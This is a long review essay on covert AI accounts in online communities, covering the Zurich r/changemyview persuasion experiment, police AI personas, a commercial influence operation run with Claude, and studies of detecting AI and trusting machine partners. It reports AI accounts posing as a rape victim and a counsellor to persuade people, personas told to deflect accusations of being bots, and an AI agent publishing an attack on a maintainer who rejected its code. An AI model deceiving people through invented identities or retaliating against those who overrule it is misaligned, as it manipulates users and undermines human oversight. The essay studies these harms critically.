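*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three versions of the system. One version saw only the post. Another also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate AI model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge chose the best in a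 knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was harmless.

Many comments relied on invented personal histories. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team, the forum's volunteer moderators, listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

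In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit let the moderators release. They classified the comments with an AI model and checked samples by hand. The account claimed an identity in 43% of comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%, but it claimed formal training or professional credentials in only 4%. Personal stories suit an impostor because readers can't look them up and asking for proof seems cruel.

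The researchers started 34 accounts, but Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, making their comments invisible to everyone else (Ho, in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The other 13 kept posting. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is about 15 comments a day on a forum that, by the researchers' count, had about 7,000 a day, so roughly one comment in 470 came from the experiment.

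### How persuasive were the accounts?

The draft's results cover only 478 posts:

| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that knew the author's guessed traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The difference between the first two rows is far too small to show that profiling helped. Imitating the forum's own style seems to have made the AI less persuasive. The version with guessed traits also ranked above 99% of individual members.

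The comparison with human members may overstate the AI accounts' advantage. The researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts had replied to because those posts were later deleted. Posters who lose interest or refuse to engage may be more likely to delete their posts, and they are also unlikely to award deltas. If the human figure includes replies to such posters, the AI had an easier audience, but the draft doesn't specify whether it does. As a rough check, dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments, with no exclusions, gives 7.7%. This is still almost three times the human rate, so the AI probably did have an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the draft reports.

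Part of any advantage may have come from lying. Most people arguing about sexual violence can't truthfully say that they survived it, and those who invent such a story take some risk. The AI accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument. The researchers did not test a version that was forbidden to invent a personal history, and the released archive does not show which version wrote which comment, so nobody can now separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of false testimony. A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion, since a person can award one for a single point they had overlooked and hold the same opinion a week later.

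According to the draft, members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Some may have had suspicions and kept quiet, because Rule 3 discourages members from raising such concerns in public. At least one member, Logan MacGregor, was suspicious. He kept seeing the same account in threads he had joined and thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign. He did not report it, and became a moderator soon afterwards. He told the podcast Community Signal, in *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, that he felt bad about having done nothing.

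### How members found out

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished. The moderators asked for the list of accounts and the ethics documents, got both quickly, and complained to the university. They waited almost six weeks, until 26 April, to tell members because they wanted to give the university time to reply. Some members thought the moderators should have told them sooner.

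The researchers said AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They argued that people who know they are in an experiment don't behave as they would around someone who really means to manipulate them. They also said the university's ethics committee had approved their approach. According to the university, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but its advice was not binding. The moderators said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" reviewed by the committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

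The point about realism has some merit, since an experiment on people who have agreed to it can't show whether a working community would notice intruders. But it doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators. An expert interviewed by the Swiss research magazine Horizons said that a study may sometimes go ahead without participants' consent if the risk is low and no other method would work, but that researchers in a community still need permission from whoever runs it. The moderators say they would have refused. They cooperate with researchers who ask, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving live members.

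At first the university gave the project's leader a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but said that blocking publication was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights the study yields". After the story reached the press, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers said they would not publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised and promised to stop using the data. It took publicity to get the apology and the promise not to publish, which the moderators' private complaint had not achieved.

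The members of r/changemyview learned much more than most people do after covert agents are exposed. The moderators named the 13 accounts that were still active and later the closed ones too. They left the comments up for a while, locked, so that members could read them in context. A member could check whether the stranger who had changed their mind was on the list. This was harder for people who had only read the comments, and when MacGregor gave his interview, it was still unclear whether anyone would notify those who had replied to them. Drug buyers on Hansa never got a comparable list, and British activists are still discovering undercover officers decades later.

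### What happened to the forum afterwards

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how communities changed after learning about covert AI accounts. There are no before-and-after counts of posts, departures of regular members, accusations, or deltas awarded by members, and no survey has asked members whether they trust each other less. The available evidence is what people said in the first weeks after finding out.

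The announcement drew about 1,500 comments. MacGregor described "collective outrage", and he removed a death threat against the researchers. Members argued most about the moderators' refusal to name the researchers, and they also asked how the moderators knew the researchers were real. Most of the anger was aimed at the researchers and the university. MacGregor said what they did hurt more than the spam bots his team removes every day because "these are people interacting with other people". He thought the lasting damage might be to scientists, since those best placed to help communities deal with AI were now distrusted.

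Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher who moderates a similar forum, said in CITI Program's *Engaging with Online Communities* that people might stop coming if they doubted they were talking to humans. They might also stop writing, since a careful argument takes a long time and a bot can produce something similar at once. She added that readers now have impressions of rape survivors or Black men that came from AI accounts posing as them. She considered it unclear whether the forum would recover.

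Readers reacted in different ways in the comments under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. One wrote that if such accounts became common, they would become unpersuadable. Another thought the experiment had broken "a trust that was deceptive and misplaced to begin with". A reader in a small Reddit group about a 15-year-old video game was sure its members were human because they knew many of them well. Somebody replied that Reddit was "basically 95% bots". The experiment's accounts wrote about 0.2% of the comments on r/changemyview. Other hidden bots would raise the total share, but nobody has evidence for anything like 95%.

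The records needed for a proper study probably still exist. A researcher could compare r/changemyview with other debate forums before and after 26 April 2025. The most useful measure might be how often members award deltas to comments based on personal stories, compared with comments that cite sources anyone can check. If learning about the experiment made members distrust strangers, deltas for personal stories should have fallen more. Post counts would be misleading because the experiment overlapped with an American election, when the forum was unusually busy, and activity would have dropped afterwards anyway. Counts of public accusations would miss any that moderators removed under Rule 3.

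### Fake accounts that nobody identified

In other cases the public has learned that covert AI accounts exist, but the people they approached have not learned which accounts they were.

In April 2025, 404 Media and WIRED reported that American police were buying AI personas from Massive Blue, a New York company. Its product, Overwatch, uses them to chat with targets on social media and by text message. Sample personas in its sales material included a "college protester" and a "radicalized AI", described as a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman who likes baking and activism. Others posed as children to attract traffickers. The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, had a $360,000 contract. By the summer of 2024, the personas had led to no known arrests. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried the product and did not renew.

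No protest group is known to have discovered one of these personas among its members, so there is no reaction to study. News of the personas is still relevant to how activists think about strangers. Police could never have put an undercover officer like Mark Kennedy in every small campaign, but a persona that only chats costs little enough to try on people who would never have justified one. It can't attend meetings, though, and groups such as those in New York and Madrid do much of their business in person.

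AI companies describe similar accounts in reports on the misuse of their own models. Jaidka and Ahmed note that these reports show people using language models to write comments and invent personas for political influence, often without attracting much attention. In one of the more elaborate cases, described in an April 2025 Anthropic report, a commercial operator used the company's Claude model to run more than 100 political personas on social networks for paying clients. The model wrote comments and decided when an account should like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of their posts went viral. The operator instructed the personas to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm, as a real person might.

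Advertisers have a financial reason to plant recommendations on Reddit, because chatbots often quote the site as a source of honest opinion and can carry those recommendations to people who never visit it. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) puts the price of an upvote at two cents and the cost of lifting a post into the range that chatbots quote at about 40 cents. Sellers also offer old accounts, which look more trustworthy than new ones.

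Learning that covert accounts exist, without identifying them, makes everyone think such accounts are more common but doesn't help them rule anyone out. Members of r/changemyview could at least check a name against the moderators' list, while people who have read about Overwatch know only that a friendly stranger could be a persona.

### Open-source projects

Open-source software has code that anyone may read and improve. Its maintainers, often volunteers, review changes and bug reports from strangers. In 2025 and 2026, many maintainers complained about a flood of AI-written contributions from people who had not checked them. Reviewing these took up the maintainers' time, but few of them feared betrayal.

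The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, says that more than 15% of reports described a real flaw in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This removes the incentive to send in guesses, but honest researchers also lose their payment.

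Other projects restricted who could contribute. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders. The next month Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that lets newcomers contribute only after an existing member vouches for them. Members can also block someone by denouncing them.

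Communities sometimes reject AI contributors that are open about being AI. In February 2026, a self-identified AI agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a program for drawing graphs. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal because the project wanted a human in charge of each contribution and had set that task aside for human beginners. The agent then published an article attacking him. Shambaugh had good reasons to refuse, but a refusal like this might lead someone who wants AI-written code accepted not to disclose that AI wrote it.

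### Disclosure rules

Many communities now ban AI-written posts or require members to label them. Their moderators worry that such posts are often inaccurate or off the point, and that members will no longer feel they are talking to each other. Reddit has left the decision to each community. Its own rules allow people to write posts with AI, according to Slashdot.

A rule does little to stop an agent that intends to deceive. r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers knowingly broke the rule. The ban did help after they were exposed, because the moderators could point to a clear violation.

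Distrust of AI falls mostly on members who admit to using it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies of what happens when people disclose AI use, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosure consistently lowered trust, though less among people who already liked AI. Readers in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) trusted AI-altered posts as much as human ones when nobody told them about the AI. A member who corrects their grammar with a chatbot and says so therefore loses some trust that they would have kept by saying nothing. Non-native speakers and disabled people who depend on such tools would face this loss most often.

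Even when a community openly allows AI, its use may cast doubt on people who don't use it. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people write supportive replies in mental health forums, feared that if the public knew about the tool, readers would begin to doubt every comment. One imagined people thinking, "they're not actually reading my post". The study did not measure whether this happens, but if it does, better AI writing would not remove the harm.

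Jaidka and Ahmed also doubt that disclosure is enough, and they propose independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible. An audit could test a commercial product, but not a model that someone runs privately under an ordinary username.

### Detection

Reddit's automatic filters did better against the Zurich accounts than members did, stopping 21 of 34 (62%) within two weeks. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward and had since improved its tools. But the 13 accounts that got through were enough for the whole experiment, and operators lose very little when an account is blocked if they can replace it for free.

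The filters probably recognised suspicious account behaviour, because machine-written text is hard to identify. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detection programs on 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities, and neither found that machine-written answers had increased more in communities where people ask for information than in others. However, one program could reliably recognise only GPT-4o in comments, and the other only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The study could have missed text from other models, as well as a rise that affected all the communities equally.

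The Zurich comments had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all of them appealed to some authority, such as outside sources or personal experience, while earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments did not. Disagreement with the other person was also far more common in the Zurich comments. Jaidka and Ahmed have not yet compared these comments with human replies in the same threads.

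This pattern would not have helped a member judge an individual comment. Even if 95% of the AI comments and only 10% of the human ones had the telltale style, about 2% of the comments in that style would have been AI, because only one comment in 470 was. Looking at an account's whole history would work better, because one person is unlikely to have been a surrogate mother, a lawyer and a veteran. But Reddit lets users hide much of their history, and people who do so for privacy would look more suspicious.

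CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that newer AI filters prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments daily. Neither figure shows how many covert accounts the filters miss or how many real people they remove. If 1% of the removed accounts belonged to real people, about 1,000 people would lose their accounts each day. Members who are shadow-banned may not realise why nobody answers them.

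Reddit is also offering moderators an optional AI tool that judges whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators choose whether it removes posts itself or only flags them. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August. The tool could relieve volunteers such as MacGregor, whose team was struggling with its backlog during the experiment. But members may also object to AI deleting posts automatically in a space meant for humans.

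### Proving that an account is human

In March 2026, eleven months after the exposure, Reddit announced a new policy under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that accounts using automation in permitted ways now carry an "[App]" label. Reddit may require accounts that behave like bots to prove that a person is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. The company's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the checks "will not apply to most users", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

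The main method is a passkey, a secret key stored on a phone or computer that its owner unlocks with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. Like a PGP signature, it proves that someone controls the key, but not who wrote the text or whom the writer works for. The Zurich accounts would probably have passed, because a researcher was already reading every comment and could have unlocked a phone when asked. Reddit's stated aim is that "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not" (Biometric Update, *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*). A passkey can't guarantee that if the person is pasting in replies from a chatbot.

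A check of this kind makes it harder to run thousands of accounts without staff. A stricter one would limit each person to one account, which is close to Friedman and Resnick's proposal for a name that people can get only once. Reddit is considering World ID, a service run by OpenAI head Sam Altman that scans people in person with a device called an orb. A one-account limit would have cut the Zurich experiment from 34 accounts to one for each colleague willing to take part. Enforcing the limit with scans would also keep out people who live far from a scanner or refuse to hand over biometric data. Some people have a good reason for a second account, such as asking about an abusive partner without using their usual name.

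In some countries, age-verification laws may force Reddit to use government identity documents, which Huffman says is not his preferred method. Using them would create a record that others could steal or demand. People who write about their illnesses or immigration status may keep quiet as a result, and they are among those who benefit most from a pseudonymous forum.

Ordinary users will probably face some of the selective checks. Reddit also plans to make it easier to report suspected bots, and Elmas found that public suspicion on Twitter fell mainly on ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English. Still, a private check that takes a few seconds is much easier on users than a public accusation, and unlike the livestreamed drawing tests in Chinese art communities, it quickly clears most innocent people. Reddit has not published how many accounts it has asked to verify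 or how many failed.

### Vouching and closing to outsiders

Under a vouching system, a community checks whether somebody trusted knows a stranger instead of whether the stranger is human. This suits software projects, where maintainers can judge a newcomer's past work. PsychForum's version was stricter because sellers were financially liable when they vouched for somebody. Without such a penalty, people may vouch out of politeness. An agent can also earn a recommendation through patience, as Kennedy did, and patience takes little effort for an AI account. The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, in four months.

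These restrictions hurt newcomers who know nobody. Many programmers began by fixing a small error in a stranger's project, and a student without contacts can no longer do that at tldraw. Nobody has published figures on how many genuine contributors the restrictions turn away or how many hours they save. A project with a few busy maintainers may still be right to adopt them, because a project that exhausts its volunteers will stop accepting contributions from anybody.

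r/changemyview has less room to protect itself in this way. Its members want to hear from people who disagree with them, and a forum that admitted only friends of friends would soon lose the variety that makes it useful. MacGregor, who has worked in emergency planning, compared the forum to critical infrastructure, where every gain in security makes a place harder to enter. If meeting in person became the only way to be sure of talking to a human, he said, the internet would "cease to have value at all".

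## How do people treat a partner who might be a machine?

Nobody measured whether members of r/changemyview trusted strangers less after learning about the Zurich accounts. Experimenters can measure such effects by telling each participant that their partner is a person, is an AI, or could be either. Members of a forum that has just discovered covert AI accounts are in the third situation, unless they can work out which accounts are human.

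### Telling people from machines in a chat

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with 126 students and 158 paid online participants in chats of up to five minutes, then with another 205 online participants in 15-minute chats. Some AI models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation.

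| Machine | Length of chat | Games in which the judge took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
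| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

Judges who guessed at random would have picked the machine as the human half the time. Whenever a judge picked the machine, they also took a real person for a machine, and this happened in almost three out of four games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. Student judges could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, but they still picked the machine over a fellow student 69% of the time. Jones and Bergen think judges compare each partner with their own idea of how a human behaves. A model can fit that idea better than a real person who writes stiffly.

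More time may help people a little. Among online participants, LLaMa won 65% of the short games and 56% of the long ones, but the difference could be chance.

Most judges made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings, which models imitate easily. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better at the task anyway. These tactics would also be out of place when greeting a new member of a support group. Knowing a lot about language models or using chatbots often did not reliably make judges more accurate.

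Using a small language doesn't clearly help people spot a machine either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected judges to beat chance because the language and culture would be harder for a model to imitate. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell people from machines, but enough to rule out a strong one.

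Judges in both tests knew that one of their two partners was a machine, an advantage that forum members lack. In Human or Not, an online game from 2023, players instead had a single partner for two minutes. More than 1.5 million people played in its first month (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*). *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that players recognised 60% of the bots and 73% of the humans, which means they mistook about 27% of the humans for bots. Like the members of r/RealOrAI, such judges would mostly accuse real people wherever bots are rare.

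Forums differ from these games because several people talk at once and most members only read. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, and everyone, including the models, then said who was human. People sometimes took models for humans, though the experiment is too small to give a reliable rate. Readers who cannot ask questions also seem to do badly. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who read transcripts of earlier Turing tests rated GPT-4 as human more often than they did the real humans.

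Speech is easier to judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues judged them correctly 73% of the time, while the best of nine AI models given the same task was correct 63% of the time.

### Recognising AI writing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people in general cannot reliably tell AI from human better than chance. People did clearly better than guessing in all three studies of voices, three of seven studies of images, and two of 24 studies of text. In the study closest to forum life, 565 Americans judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and they performed at about chance level.

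The review probably underestimates some readers, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each had judged. Seven of the studies had eight raters or fewer. If eight raters were right 75% of the time, the margin would run from about 41% to 93%, so the result would not count as better than chance. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written statements, but this method would not count even their results as better than chance.

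Larger studies support the low estimate for ordinary readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged people's descriptions of themselves, such as those in online profiles, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who use language models every day for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away.

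This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen, who found no reliable benefit from frequent chatbot use, but the tasks were different. The expert readers had whole articles, while the judges saw messages of at most 300 characters from models told to write like a teenager online. An experienced moderator might therefore recognise a long AI-written essay but miss a short, slangy comment by the same model.

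Warning people that they may meet a machine could help them notice it. In one study in Ramos's review, participants identified their chat partner correctly 52% of the time without a warning and 85% of the time with one, but the study included only 21 people, all women. Jones and Bergen's judges were all warned and still could not reliably identify the models with personas, so a warning probably helps only against an AI that does little to pass as human.

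An account that acts without writing much is even harder to identify. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 647 people saw pairs of decisions from simple money games, one made by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to tell them apart. In four of the five games, they did no better than chance. They usually did better when they also saw a written reason for each decision, because ChatGPT gave technical explanations about expected payoffs and people wrote plainly. The study used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a newer model with a persona would probably not write so technically.

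### When people know that the partner is an AI

The classic experiment on this question comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. In this game each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. About half the participants received false information about whether their partner was a person or a bot.

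Bots were better than people at keeping a partner cooperative, as long as the partner believed they were human. Revealing that a partner was a bot cut cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. Participants treated supposed bots noticeably differently only from the second round, whatever the partner had just done, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

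Dvorak and colleagues repeated the comparison with a language model and more kinds of decision. Their 2,905 players played five games once each with a partner, and ChatGPT sometimes decided on the partner's behalf. A real person still received the partner's winnings, so players who were mean to the AI took money from that person.

| Decision | Partner decides | AI decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
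| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Makes the most common choice when both must match | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when splitting 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People who had used ChatGPT before reacted no better than those who had not. Having the AI imitate the other person's stated preferences did not help either.

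Lower cooperation can mean distrust, or it can mean that people feel free to exploit a machine. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate in return. A prisoner's dilemma can't separate the two motives, because someone who trusts his partner completely still earns more by betraying him. The stag hunt can separate them, because a player earns 8 if both cooperate and only 5 if he lets a cooperating partner down. A selfish player who trusted the AI would therefore cooperate, so the fall from 76% to 70% is more likely to come from distrust than from greed. That distrust was mistaken, since ChatGPT always cooperated.

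In the game about trusting a partner with money, by contrast, caution helped participants, because ChatGPT often kept what they sent it. The same wariness cost them money in another game, which suggests that they were reacting to the word "AI" and had little idea how the model would play.

Newer experiments find that the penalty shrinks or disappears when people can talk to the AI or see how it behaves. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they cooperated with an AI as much as with a person once they could exchange messages, even a single time. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the other player's last move, which 40% did. Nobody was found to use that strategy with the AI, where the most common one was to cooperate every time. That strategy was used by 40% of people playing with the AI and 15% of those playing with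 a human. When cooperation broke down, the human almost always betrayed first.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), people talked to a language model before playing a single game. They cooperated at high rates when the model was instructed to care about fairness, but not when it was instructed to be selfish or simply cooperative. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people and one bot decided how much to pay into a common fund, and the researchers presented the bot as either a human or an AI. Contributions depended on how much the group had been giving, and the label made no clear difference. But participants saw only anonymous group results, so they could not have singled out the bot.

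In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study, the bots could not talk, and players could not ask their partners what they intended. The ten-point penalty is probably a fair estimate for silent partners, but it is likely too high for forum accounts, which can hold a conversation.

### When the partner could be either

Dvorak and colleagues also had a group in which the partner could secretly let ChatGPT make their decision. Players in that group did so 41% of the time when they had the option, and they expected others to do so fairly often. They still treated their unknown partners like humans in every decision in every game. A combined index of how much people's choices added to both players' earnings was 0.69 with a known human, 0.65 with a known AI and 0.71 with a partner who could be either.

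If people had averaged the two cases, weighted by how often partners really used the AI, the index for an unknown partner would have been about 0.67. Instead, they seem to have given the partner the benefit of the doubt. Dunning and colleagues found that people trust strangers partly because refusing to feels like an insult. This may explain the result, since a partner who might be a person could still be insulted.

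The design may exaggerate the contrast. People in the groups with a known AI made two decisions side by side, one for a human partner and one for the AI, which encourages them to treat the two differently. People with an unknown partner made only one decision.

Players in the uncertain group also had no text or other information to judge their partner by. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues had participants read short profiles of Airbnb hosts and rate how far they would trust them, from 0 to 100. In the first of three studies, the researchers told half of the 389 participants that AI had written all the profiles and the other half that the hosts had. The average rating was 66.6 in both groups.

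In the second study, 197 people heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. The causation could run in either direction, since people may also decide that a host they dislike used AI.

The third study ruled that out by choosing the profiles in advance. Other people had sorted them by whether they looked AI-written or human-written, and 208 participants then rated a mixture of the two under one of four conditions. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression.

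| What participants heard | Human-looking profiles | AI-looking profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Some are AI-written, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Some are AI-written, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Some are AI-written, and they had to judge each one first | 69.4 | 66.2 |

AI-looking profiles scored lower relative to the others among participants who had heard about AI than among those who had heard nothing about it. The difference was about 3 points without labels, 4 with labels and 5 when participants had to look for signs of AI. The 3-point difference is the least certain because it is statistically significant in only one of the paper's two models.

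On this evidence, people treat a partner who might be an AI no worse than one they know is an AI. Dvorak and colleagues found no penalty when people were unsure whether their partner was an AI, and Jakesch and colleagues found a smaller penalty without labels than with them. But without correct labels to keep the penalty on the AI, part of it can fall on people who resemble one.

### Which real people lose trust

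Human hosts wrote every profile in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, so the people who lost participants' trust were humans whose writing seemed mechanical, usually because it read like a list and lacked personal details. Participants largely agreed on which profiles looked AI-written, so the same hosts would have lost trust repeatedly.

Suspicion of AI doesn't seem to hurt people whose profiles look human. Human-looking profiles scored as well when participants believed that some profiles were AI-written as when nobody had mentioned AI. General suspicion would have lowered the scores in both columns of the table. The only possible sign of this was among participants who had to judge each profile first. Their average score for all profiles was about 2 points lower than that of the group told nothing about AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

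Dvorak and colleagues can't tell whether the presence of AI made participants a little colder towards everybody, because all of them knew that AI was involved somewhere. Even the figures for partners known to be human come from people who were already thinking about ChatGPT, and the study had no comparison group that had never heard of it.

People treat a human partner worse when they mistake him for a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues falsely told 180 people that their human partner was a bot, and these players cooperated less than those who knew their partner was human. When the experiment's actual bots played people who knew they were bots, they learned to predict less cooperation and became less likely to seek it. A person mistaken for a bot might also become less cooperative, which would then seem to confirm the mistake.

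### What a short game leaves out

Participants in these three experiments learned about the AI before they made any decisions. Forum members usually find out after they have argued with a covert AI account or comforted it, and that discovery can feel like a betrayal in a way that an advance warning does not. Someone who gives a stranger the benefit of the doubt in a game might not do so a week after learning that a rape survivor he had sympathised with did not exist.

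The AI in these games also had no hidden employer. ChatGPT made decisions for another player who wanted to win a small sum, and those decisions usually left both players better off. A covert AI agent may be working for the police, an advertiser or a foreign government, so community members have to worry about its purpose as well as whether it is a machine. The results for known AI partners measure only the reaction to a machine, so they probably understate the reaction to a covert agent.

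In most of the games, the players had no history together and would not meet again. Dvorak and colleagues gave players no feedback between games, and caution that people might correct their mistaken ideas about AI if they played repeatedly. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues saw no such correction over 50 rounds, but their players were paired anonymously and could not talk. Members of a community know each other's names, have often read years of each other's posts and can ask a third person for an opinion. None of the studies tested whether knowing someone for a long time protects them from suspicion or makes the discovery worse, as it did for Mark Kennedy's friends.

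Above all, players could not opt out. A member who doubts that a forum is full of people can stop posting, which harms the others more than a slightly less generous decision would. An experiment closer to a real exposure would let people talk and trade for several sessions, tell a randomly chosen half that some of their partners had been machines, and then invite everyone to another session with new partners. The number who declined would matter as much as how the rest behaved.

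## What would happen to trust if covert AI agents became common?

No study has followed a community for long after it learned of covert AI agents, so forecasts have to be based on Hansa, the encrypted phone networks and the infiltrated activist groups. How far those cases apply depends on how closely a covert AI agent resembles an undercover officer.

### How AI agents differ from human ones

| | Human covert agent | Covert AI agent |
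|---|---|---|
| Cost | A salary, often for years | Very little per post, plus some of the operator's time |
| Number | Usually one or a few per group | Dozens or thousands for one operator |
| What a victim may lose | Freedom, a livelihood or a relationship | Usually time or money, but freedom if police run the agent |
| How people find out | Police announce it, or a friend discovers it | A platform, an AI company or a leak reveals it, usually without naming the accounts |
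| Does it end? | Yes, when the officer leaves or the market closes | Not necessarily |
| Does meeting in person settle the matter? | No | It rules out a machine, but not a person who posts with one |

Running AI accounts is far cheaper than paying undercover officers, and the price is falling. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) cites experiments in which small language models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has tested these models in a real campaign. Platforms add some cost by blocking accounts, but the Zurich researchers needed only about 2.6 attempts for each account that got past Reddit's filters, a loss rate that would probably lead a police force to abandon undercover work.

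Covert AI agents are cheap enough that a community can no longer rely on being too unimportant to infiltrate. It was never worth paying an undercover officer to join a gardening forum, but a fertiliser company might think it worth paying for an AI-run account there.

Asking other members for a second opinion also becomes less reliable when covert agents are common, because one operator's accounts can vouch for each other. Computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) repeats a story about a moderator who removed a newcomer's apparently AI-written post, after which a group of new accounts wrote in the newcomer's support. This is one anecdote, and nobody established who ran the accounts. Still, it suggests that a worried member should choose whom to ask. If 5% of accounts are covert AI agents, three members picked at random will all be agents only about once in 8,000 tries. If the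 member posts an open question instead, every reply could come from the same operator.

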